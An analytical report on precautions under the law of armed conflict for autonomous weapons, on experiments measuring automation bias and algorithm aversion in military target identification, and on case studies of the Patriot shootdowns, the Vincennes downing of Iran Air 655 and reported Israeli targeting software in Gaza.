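**Warning.** Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The American paper suggests warning civilian aircraft about an automatic air-defence system, which is practical because the system protects a known place. A warning to stay off the road until eight would protect the commuters, but it would also prompt the gun's crew to leave. If nobody knows where the munition will strike, the warning may have to cover a whole district, and people who need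 water or food will probably go out anyway.

The United States notes that different people in a chain of command carry out these duties. This works only if they share their assumptions. If one unit warns drivers to stay away until eight and an officer elsewhere extends the search until nine, both may think civilians are protected, even though drivers could return during the last hour of the search.

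### Whether someone must be able to cancel

Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful, but it does not specify who must notice this, or how.

Several states infer that a person must supervise the weapon in real time and be able to intervene. Otherwise, an attacker could escape the duty by avoiding the information that would trigger it. Other states reply that the duty requires only what is feasible. They point out that a strict requirement could outlaw fire-and-forget missiles, and they doubt that a human supervisor adds much in fighting at machine speed.

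Germany has argued that precautions do not "necessarily" require human intervention. In its view, a weapon may deactivate itself, and users can rely on it if they have sufficient assurance that it will behave foreseeably and lawfully.

The ICRC summarizes the duty as requiring attackers to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack, which gives the second group some support. But an attacker who could have used a munition with a working link cannot rely on this, because Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon.

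Some experts at SIPRI's workshop thought states must develop weapons that preserve the user's ability to cancel an attack. Others considered fail-safes only features that a commander takes into account when choosing a weapon, so a weapon without them could still be lawful in limited circumstances. The second view fits the wording of Article 57 better, because the duty to cancel applies to attacks, not to weapons development. Even under that view, a commander has few lawful uses for a weapon that nobody can stop.

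For the gun on the road, the commander would not need a live link if the search ended at six. A four-hour search would require either a link or another way to respond to the morning traffic.

### Limits and abort rules set in advance

Lawyers who consider existing law sufficient do not have to claim that a machine can weigh lives against military advantage. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) states that the machine need not be programmed to make law-of-war assessments. People can make these assessments beforehand and build the results into the mission. Collateral-damage software could supply the traffic figures, the commander could end the search at six, and the munition could abort if its camera detected another vehicle within 50 metres of the gun.

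Such an abort rule would prevent nearly every strike on this road during the rush hour, even if the commander forgot to set a time limit. If cars are spread at random and *m* is the average number within range, the chance that none is there is e^(−*m*). That chance is 98% between four and five, 90% between five and six, 37% between six and seven, and 0.7% after seven.

In 2013, Schmitt made the more ambitious proposal that armed forces could set a conservative maximum of civilian harm for each type of target and adjust it as the battle changed. He doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage by themselves. His proposal therefore depends on someone updating the maximum. In the example, that person would need to learn that the gun had broken down and be able to send the new maximum to the munition.

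The simple abort rule also has gaps. It would protect a passing car but not a family asleep in a house beside the road, or the water main under the road. The rule also depends on software that can make mistakes. If the camera missed one car in ten at random, the chance of a strike going ahead after seven would rise only from 0.7% to 1.1%, but in fog the camera might miss every car.

A rule that can only stop a strike is still much easier to justify than one that authorises it. Most participants in SIPRI's workshop thought that engineers might be able to encode doubt about whether a target is civilian, but that this should be a fail-safe added to human judgement. The same approach suits proportionality. If the camera counts a car that isn't there, the army loses a chance to destroy the gun. If it misses a car, the people inside are no worse off than without the rule, unless the commander extended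 the search to eight because of the rule. The ICRC is therefore right that such features are not sufficient precautions by themselves.

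## Experiments on how people judge automated target recommendations

An abort rule will not stop a strike if fog hides a passing car from the munition's camera. AI decision-support systems have a different safeguard, which is that a person must approve each target recommendation. This protects civilians only if that person is more likely to reject wrong recommendations than right ones. An officer who approves every recommendation provides no protection, and one who rejects a fifth of them at random reduces the number of strikes without making the remaining ones more accurate.

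Experiments can test whether people can judge automated target recommendations, because researchers can control when the advice is wrong. The results so far are mixed. Some participants followed a machine's guesses, while others ignored correct labels.

### Right and wrong advice

People can rely too much on a machine, which is called automation bias, or reject its output when it is accurate enough to follow, which is called algorithm aversion. Experimenters usually sort decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it.

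| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| The advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Automation bias and algorithm aversion can both kill civilians. An officer with automation bias might attack a farmer's lorry because software wrongly labelled it a troop carrier. Algorithm aversion might lead an officer to disbelieve a correct label and attack an ambulance. Aversion therefore has the same effect as caution when the software recommends a strike, but not when it recommends against one.

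People can also rely too much on software when it gives no advice. An officer who expects a warning about nearby civilians may stop looking for them when no warning appears. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and following wrong advice an error of commission. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system, even though the user formally makes the final decision.

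The table can be unfair to people because it classifies each decision separately. Suppose an officer alone classifies 80% of vehicles correctly and the software 95%, their mistakes are independent, and half the vehicles are military. In every 100 vehicles, they will disagree on 23 on average, and the software will be right in 19 of those cases and the officer in four. If the officer cannot get more information, they will make the fewest mistakes by always following the software, yet the table would count four of those decisions as automation bias.

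Suppose snow cuts the software's accuracy to 60%. The officer and the software will disagree about 44 vehicles, and the officer will be right about 32 of them, so the habit of following the software is now a bad one. To know when to follow it, the officer has to know how accurate it is in the current conditions.

Under international humanitarian law, doubt counts in favour of civilian status, so an officer might be right to hold fire although the software is usually more accurate. Even in good weather, a vehicle that the software classifies as a tank and the officer identifies as a lorry has a 17% chance of being a lorry.

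### Aircraft identification at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. The cadets did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was missing altogether, so nobody could be certain.

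In most rounds, after the cadets answered, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

In an earlier survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Kahn and her colleagues selected the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university as their comparison group.

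Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds, compared with 11.6% for the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group. Cadets switched more often with a tested adviser (8.5% of rounds) than with one still in testing (4.6%), while the public switched at almost the same rate with both.

The paper's summary tables give higher switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Rounds without advice cannot account for it, because they made up only about one round in nine, and counting them all as "no switch" would lower the rates only to about 12% and 20%. Cadets switched a little over half as often as the public in both sets of figures, so that comparison is more reliable than the rates themselves.

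The cadets responded sensibly to the description, since a tested adviser deserves more weight. Their response could not have helped them in this experiment because the "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. The result shows that claims about testing influence cadets, so an army that issues software with an inflated test record could mislead them.

### How often they followed wrong advice

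Switching can be right or wrong, so Kahn and colleagues separately measured how often people followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where anyone could check it against the guide. The public did so in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%.

Those percentages understate the risk because their denominators, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates rates of 18.2% for the public (95% confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3%) and 8.3% for the cadets (4.4 to 12.1%).

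The public and cadets reportedly rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 45.1% and 44.4% respectively. The paper concludes that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not seem to make them less averse to algorithms. But these figures appear to include people who agreed with the advice from the start and so had nothing to change.

The AI's advice should have been right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, and the paper counts 229 of those as aversion. The cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice. If they did as well in these rounds, their first answer already matched the advice in about 199 of the 258, and the AI corrected them in the other 59. They would then have accepted 29 corrections and rejected about 30, so the rest of the 229 would be rounds in which they already agreed with the AI.

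The same calculation for the public, who scored 52% in practice, suggests that they rejected about four-fifths of the corrections.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
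| Rejected right advice that contradicted their first answer (rough estimate) | 80% | 50% |

The last row is only a rough estimate, because time limits and hidden features probably made people less accurate than in practice. But it suggests that cadets may have used the AI better, accepting more of its corrections and fewer of its mistakes. If so, the paper's evidence for equal aversion comes mostly from its method of counting.

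### Why the cadets did better

The simplest explanation is that cadets were better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely above the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two answers. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have little reason to stick to their first answer and no way to notice that the advice is wrong.

After statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI, the odds that a cadet would follow wrong advice were still about 60% lower. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Someone who can identify 70% of aircraft will get three or fewer out of five right nearly half the time, so the adjustment probably doesn't remove all of the difference in skill.

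The study did not assign people to West Point at random, so it cannot show that the academy's efforts to teach cadets about AI worked, although Defense One (2026) credited those efforts. The cadets volunteered and received a small amount of course credit, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more familiar. They all attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Defense One also described the error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", but the study used only a sentence of advice.

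Cadets scored much higher than the public on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, but in the model, the index did not predict who followed wrong advice. This counts against the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets, since we would then expect people with higher scores to follow wrong advice less often. General military training, selection or paying more attention could explain the result equally well.

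The cadets' attitudes are at least consistent with healthy doubt about AI. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to think it had many beneficial uses. But slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the public clearly agreed.

The larger survey gives more reason to think that background in AI matters. In Horowitz and Kahn's model, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it too much until they learn its limits.

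The fall at the top of the scale is based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86. The study also counted every switch, whether or not the advice was right, so someone who switched 25% of the time did not necessarily trust AI too much. Horowitz and Kahn report one result about accuracy. Among people who had done worst during practice, the accuracy of decisions about AI corrections rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

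People with below-average trust in AI responded about equally to a tested algorithm and to one still in testing, while those with more trust switched substantially more often for the tested one. Giving a sceptical operator better test results may therefore change very little.

### Advice about an image that has gone

In the West Point experiment, participants could still compare the aircraft with the guide, at least in the easier rounds. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), they had to rely on memory. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

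A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had said beforehand that it could make mistakes and that the decisions belonged to the participant. The researchers had also reminded all participants that mistakes could kill children.

| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
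| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, people were less accurate than chance after the robot disagreed with them. They reversed their decisions about whether to kill roughly as often as they reversed their identifications.

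The participants mistakenly assumed that the robot was good at the task, but given that assumption, switching to its answer was not simply irrational. The online group rated the robot's ability 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. If someone who is right 72% of the time believes that the robot is right 90% of the time, they should expect it to be right in 78% of their disagreements, so switching makes sense. If the robot is actually guessing, it is right in only 28% of them.

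The participants had almost no way to discover this, because nobody told them after a round whether they had been right. Their only clue was that the robot disagreed with them in six of the twelve rounds. A robot with 90% accuracy would have disagreed in about four, and hardly anyone would notice the difference.

Officers may likewise approve hundreds of recommendations without ever learning which were wrong, if nobody can establish after a strike who was in the building. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military procedures and that soldiers might behave differently. An officer would normally have more evidence than the memory of an image shown for two-thirds of a second. The experiment is best read as a warning about what can happen when a reviewer has little evidence except the machine's recommendation.

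People were somewhat less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which would protect some civilians. People who were more confident in their first answer were also more likely to keep it when the robot disagreed. In the laboratory, initial confidence averaged 66% among those who kept their answer and 49% among those who changed it.

The robot's appearance mattered little. When tested online, a humanoid robot and a plain machine that talked persuaded people in 68 to 69% of disagreements, compared with 65% for a machine that displayed its assessment in a text box. Talking may therefore make a machine slightly more persuasive, but these robots used short stock phrases. A language model that could generate arguments for its assessment might be considerably more persuasive.

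### Soldiers who ignored or distrusted the software

Trainee officers in Australia behaved quite differently. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 of them in August and September 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds through the sight of a simulated remote gun and decided whether to shoot a stranger who approached a friendly soldier. The stranger might carry a rifle or a camera, for example. Some clips had labels like those of real recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

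Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they saw over the labels. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore all of them.

If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, trainees made the correct decision in about 93% of the sharper clips with a rifle but only 29% of those with a camera, where they usually shot the person holding it. Correct labels had plenty of room to reduce these mistakes but did not detectably do so.

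With 81 participants, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The margins of error are too wide to rule out a change from 50% to 60% correct decisions, which would matter a great deal to the people who might be targeted.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the largest experimental study of military personnel on this question, which used a replica of an AI system for military targeting. According to *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security post about the paper, its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found strong distrust of the AI ("algorithm aversion"), especially when a strike would cause much collateral damage.

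Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, thinks the claim that officers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence because legal scholars have repeated it so often.

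He is right that many people had assumed it, and a test on military personnel with a realistic interface is more relevant than one on students with a robot. But comparing AI with human sources doesn't address a large part of the worry. Suppose officers approve 90% of the targets that analysts propose and 80% of those that software proposes, and a third of both are wrong. The officers would be averse to the software by this measure but would still approve many wrong targets from it.

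A lower approval rate also does not show which recommendations the officers rejected. If they mostly rejected bad targets, their reluctance helped civilians and was not a bias. The reluctance would be aversion in the strict sense only if the software deserved as much trust as the analysts.

People may also object to software more when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers on military moral dilemmas, participants often doubted that the robot understood right and wrong. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. No participant with a robot adviser described following it blindly. People's stated reasons are weaker evidence than their behavior, but these fit the Israeli result, because expected collateral damage changes the question from identification to whether the harm is acceptable.

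*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which varied the features of an imaginary AI system for strategic decisions. The officers trusted the system more if its purpose was non-lethal, if it was precise and under a degree of human control, and if it had international oversight. The survey did not measure how they would react to a recommendation to strike a particular house in the next minute.

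These results conflict less than they seem to. Holbrook's participants deferred to the AI when they could not check its advice, while the Australian trainees, who could see the stranger for themselves, paid little attention to the labels. The West Point result falls between the two. The Israeli study instead tested whether people prefer a human source to a machine. People have no single tendency to trust or distrust AI that an army could measure once and correct for.

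### Warnings, explanations and other remedies

A general warning that the software makes mistakes is the least promising remedy, because it does not tell people which recommendations to doubt. Holbrook's robot gave such a warning, but most people still followed the robot when it disagreed with them. The Australian trainees were also warned, and they seem to have ignored correct labels as well as incorrect ones.

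*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) reports an experiment with an aid that labelled soldiers "friend" if it recognised them as friendly and "unknown" otherwise. An "unknown" soldier could be an enemy, or a friend whose equipment had failed. Participants who were told how reliable the "unknown" label was adjusted their decisions to it more appropriately than those who had to learn this from experience.

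Explanations help less than their popularity suggests. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), people looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated detector. They trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Explaining why the detector might make mistakes restored their trust, but it also made them rely on the detector more when this was unwarranted.

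This makes the Israeli finding about explanations hard to interpret. According to Schneier on Security, explanatory features reduced aversion to the recommendations and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of them. Closing the gap between AI and human sources was an improvement if the software was good, but if it was bad, the explanations made officers more willing to approve bad strikes. An experiment would have to compare approval of right and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, to distinguish these cases. A useful explanation would increase approval of the right recommendations and reduce approval of the wrong ones.

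An explanation is most likely to help if it names something the officer can check, such as lorries parked outside a flagged building. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt users to verify the output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which such measures reduced over-reliance on AI in planning healthy meals. But participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments already had to commit to an answer before receiving advice, and Holbrook's participants still relied on it too much. Software that shows an officer its recommendation first, as many targeting systems presumably do, may therefore produce more automation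 bias than these experiments measured.

Time pressure probably makes over-reliance worse, but these experiments give little evidence of how much. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time alone is unknown. People in the drone experiment could study the final image for as long as they liked, and they still deferred to the AI in most disagreements. Giving officers more time but no further evidence might therefore help very little.

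### When better software makes people less alert

More accurate software makes fewer wrong recommendations, but it can also lead people to check its recommendations less carefully. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 300 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

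A hypothetical example shows when it is dangerous for users to check recommendations less carefully. One system is wrong 10% of the time, and its wary users catch 60% of the mistakes, so 4% of its recommendations lead to wrong strikes. A better system is wrong 1% of the time. Its users check less carefully and catch only 10% of the mistakes, but the share of recommendations that lead to wrong strikes still falls to 0.9%. The better system is clearly preferable in ordinary conditions.

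When it snows, both systems are wrong 40% of the time. The wary users let errors through in 16% of cases, and the relaxed users in 36%. The system that is more accurate in good weather does more than twice as much harm in snow, because its users have learned that they don't need to check.

Automation bias could lead officers to approve many false recommendations when the software's errors occur together. Armies could reduce this danger by telling users when conditions differ from those in the tests, or by inserting known false recommendations among the real ones, as airport security does with images of weapons. If officers approved too many of the false ones in training, their commander would know before an actual strike.

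### Asking people when the software will fail

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon has no recommendation to accept or reject. The commander instead needs to be able to predict, before launch, where the weapon's classifier will go wrong. Experiments on advice provide little evidence of whether commanders can do this, even when the participants are soldiers.

The aircraft and drone experiments could not test whether people can recognize when a classifier is likely to be wrong, because the advice did not come from a classifier and its errors were random. The errors were unrelated to snow, camouflage or camera angle, so participants had no pattern to learn, however much they knew about AI. Wang and colleagues came closer by giving people a reliability figure, but this tested whether people can use such a figure, not whether they can tell that a figure from the desert no longer applies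 in a forest.

The experiments also did not compare machine learning with software that follows written rules. The West Point cadets responded about equally to advice from an AI and from a person, which suggests that they gave the AI's advice no special weight. That result cannot show whether an AI weapon is harder to understand than a ship's gun programmed to fire at anything fast and low.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give one group of officers a real classifier's test results, a description of its training images and some examples of its mistakes. Another group would get the same kind of information about a rule-based trigger for the same job. Both groups would estimate how many of 100 civilian lorries the weapon would attack in several places, such as open desert at noon and a snowy village at dusk. The researchers would then run both systems on recordings from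 those places and compare the results with the officers' estimates.

Suppose the classifier flags two lorries in the desert and 45 in the snowy village. An officer who predicted two in the desert and five in the village would have understood its usual performance well but would still have launched it in the village. If officers made such mistakes more often with the classifier than with the rule, that would be good evidence that machine learning makes weapons harder to understand. Researchers should also ask officers whether they would launch the weapon, since an officer who refuses because they know they cannot estimate the error rate in the village has made the right decision.

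## Human oversight of automated targeting in combat

Real combat incidents can reveal causes of error that laboratory studies may miss, because researchers who test officers in a laboratory choose the advice, the screen and the time limit. Real incidents also involve trained people who know that lives are at stake. When a US Army crew shot down a British aircraft over Kuwait in March 2003, the equipment that should have connected the crew to its headquarters was still on its way from the United States. Few experimenters would think to include missing equipment in a study, but the British inquiry listed the crew's isolation among the contributing factors.

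Cases are much weaker evidence of how often things go wrong. Governments investigate disasters, but seldom the occasions when an operator rightly overrules a machine. They also keep much of the evidence secret. Geairon notes that there is little public documentation of how militaries use AI decision-support tools, and the people who do describe these uses are often anonymous or have interests to protect.

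### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies objects by how they fly and whether they answer a coded radio signal. Engineers wrote the criteria, so the 2003 mistakes did not come from machine learning.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The software misclassified a Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's transponder, which should have answered the coded signal, had a fault that the two airmen did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition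 aircraft were using.

The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. They fired at what was actually a Tornado jet, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that US Central Command found the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules.

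The crew relied on the machine more than its accuracy warranted, but the army had taught them to. The case also weakens the idea that people can control a weapon just because they can read its rules. Someone could have noticed beforehand that a descending aircraft with a dead transponder would meet these criteria, but nobody corrected the criteria in time. Readable rules help only if somebody checks them against the traffic where the weapon will operate.

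Patriot also shot down a US Navy F-18 during the invasion, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. The two incidents killed three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the system as largely automatic and recommended giving operators more control. It also reported that the data were often insufficient to establish exactly what had failed. Its full report is classified.

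This record looks worse when measured against engagements than against sorties. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so friendly aircraft made up 18% of its eleven engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very low rate of misclassification could make friendly aircraft a large share of Patriot's engagements.

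Shooting down an ally by mistake does not break the rule of distinction, which protects civilians. The Patriot cases still matter because a crew could misjudge an airliner in the same way.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracking, transponder signals and missile control. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the system's data tapes with the crew's statements.

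The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. It flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn to aim another sent books and loose equipment flying in the control room. The missile strike came only seven minutes after the ship first detected the aircraft. The captain, William Rogers, learned of the possible threat about four minutes before firing and had less than a minute for the final decision.

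An operator had identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter after seeing a military transponder code on a display. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen, but the device that read the codes did not automatically follow the selected aircraft. It kept checking for codes near the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had left.

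The crew then came to believe the fighter was diving at them. The table compares the ship's recorded data with what the crew reported after the shooting.

| | Recorded data just before impact | Crew's report |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, from about 12,000 to 13,500 feet | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Only a code in the mode that civilian aircraft use | Also a military code associated with Iranian F-14s |
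| Type of aircraft | No identification by the sensors | F-14 |

A petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, although the readout at that position would have shown it climbing. The air-defence officer who passed the reports to Rogers could have checked them on the console in front of him, but he told the inquiry he had no reason to doubt his colleagues.

Investigators never fully explained the false altitude. They suggested that stress had led the petty officer to fit the data to an expected attack, or that other people had mistaken the falling range for the altitude. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, attributes the error to a change in track numbers. Aegis had given the airliner a new number and reused the old one for an American jet that was descending far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, the answer accurately described the jet instead of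 the airliner.

The inquiry found that the data link between the ships had not given two aircraft the same number at once, but an operator could still have asked about an outdated number. According to the inquiry's timeline, an operator called up the old number for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. That is very close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. If Cox is right, a confusing numbering system contributed to a mistake that the inquiry attributed largely to stress.

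### Whether the ship's system identified the airliner

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The US Department of Defense inquiry contradicts them. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which people still had to judge. The radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was. The airliner's transponder code was not conclusive either, because Iranian military aircraft had used the same mode.

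Aegis had accurate data showing that the aircraft was climbing steadily and sending no military code. The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if this data had been his only source of information. The crew had data pointing towards an airliner but did not use it properly.

This makes the Vincennes a poor example of algorithm aversion in the strict sense, since the crew had no machine recommendation to reject. They began by relying too much on a machine, when they accepted a single military code as proof of an F-14. But in the last minute they believed one another over the correct altitude on their consoles, which was the opposite of the Patriot crew's error of believing a wrong classification on the screen. If a navy had responded to the Tornado shootdown by teaching crews to trust their instruments less, it would have made a mistake like the one on the Vincennes more likely.

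The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, may have trusted Aegis too much without seeing its output. According to Cox, the captain judged the aircraft to be civilian but did not say so over the radio because he assumed that the cruiser, with its better radar, had better information.

Better displays might have helped more than a general lesson about trust. The large screens Rogers used could not show altitude in real time, so to learn whether the aircraft was climbing, he had to look at a separate readout or ask someone. Crowe recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen.

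Even with the tapes, senior officers could not agree on what had caused the shooting. Crowe thought the altitude reports were unlikely to have settled the decision, given the other signs of a threat. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". The armed forces were also investigating themselves, so they had an interest in the outcome. The investigators found nobody culpable, and the first version of their report to be released omitted that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters.

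The case also does not show how often crews made such mistakes. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft and other contacts, only two of them to airliners. The inquiry covers these encounters in a few lines, and nobody recovered the tapes to find out how many had come close to a similar mistake.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Patriot and Aegis crews had a few minutes to respond to one apparent attack, whereas the reported problem in Gaza is a very long list of possible targets. Lavender, an Israeli AI decision-support system, marks people as suspected militants, according to journalists. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites as targets.

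The main account of Lavender is Abraham's (2024) investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the person was male. An extract in Longreads (2024) adds that early in the war the army did not require officers to examine the underlying intelligence, although it knew that about 10% of the markings were errors. Abraham told Democracy Now! that Lavender's list had included as many as 37,000 people.

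One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review a list of 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes per name, the same list would take more than 6,000 hours. An army that wants to act on such a list quickly must therefore assign many more reviewers or accept very short reviews.

A check of the target's sex would also miss most of the likely errors. It would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a man with only a loose connection to a militant group. If the account is accurate, the review would have barely reduced the 10% error rate. Officers had neither the time nor the information to disagree with the software, so this could have happened without automation bias.

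According to The Conversation, the reports rest on six unnamed sources, and the Guardian's parallel story used the same sources, so it does not independently confirm the figures. The 20-second figure comes from one officer and may not be typical. Abraham's sources do not seem to have explained how the army measured the 10% error rate, and "error" could mean a civilian or a militant of the wrong rank.

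The Israeli military rejected much of the account. International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes the military's denial that it uses an AI system to identify "terrorist operatives". The military described its software as information management tools that help analysts. According to the AI Incident Database, it also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify targets, and it had earlier acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

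The two accounts are partly compatible. A rule can require independent examinations even if some officers spend only 20 seconds on them. The army might consider software that only ranks people in a database an information tool, while an officer who receives the top of the ranking as a list might consider it a target generator. What reviewers did remains disputed, and only records of the reviews could settle the question.

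The evidence on volume is firmer because some of it comes from a named commander. Common Dreams quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, as saying that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza and that "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". The Jewish Press (2024) dates his interview with the news site Ynet to June 2023, before the war. At that rate, a team reviewing targets for ten hours a day would have six minutes for each one.

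Kochavi was promoting the system, and outsiders have doubted how capable it is. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, calls it unlikely that Israel was using AI as sophisticated and autonomous as reports implied. But simple software can also produce a long list of targets, which leaves reviewers just as short of time.

### Mistakes and accepted deaths

In December 2024, Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post reported further on how the army used these tools. Kahn and colleagues cite this report when they say that early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. They are right to draw attention to commanders' choices, but the report is weaker support for their claim about the short reviews because, according to The Jerusalem Post, it also described a debate among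 senior officers over whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny.

Commanders can set the score at which a person goes on the target list, which affects how many mistakes the list contains. They can also set the number of civilian deaths that officers may accept in a strike. All Israel News quotes the Post's report, in which sources said that Israel had "significantly expanded" this number compared with its past practice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) cites +972's figure of 15 to 20 accepted civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking militant.

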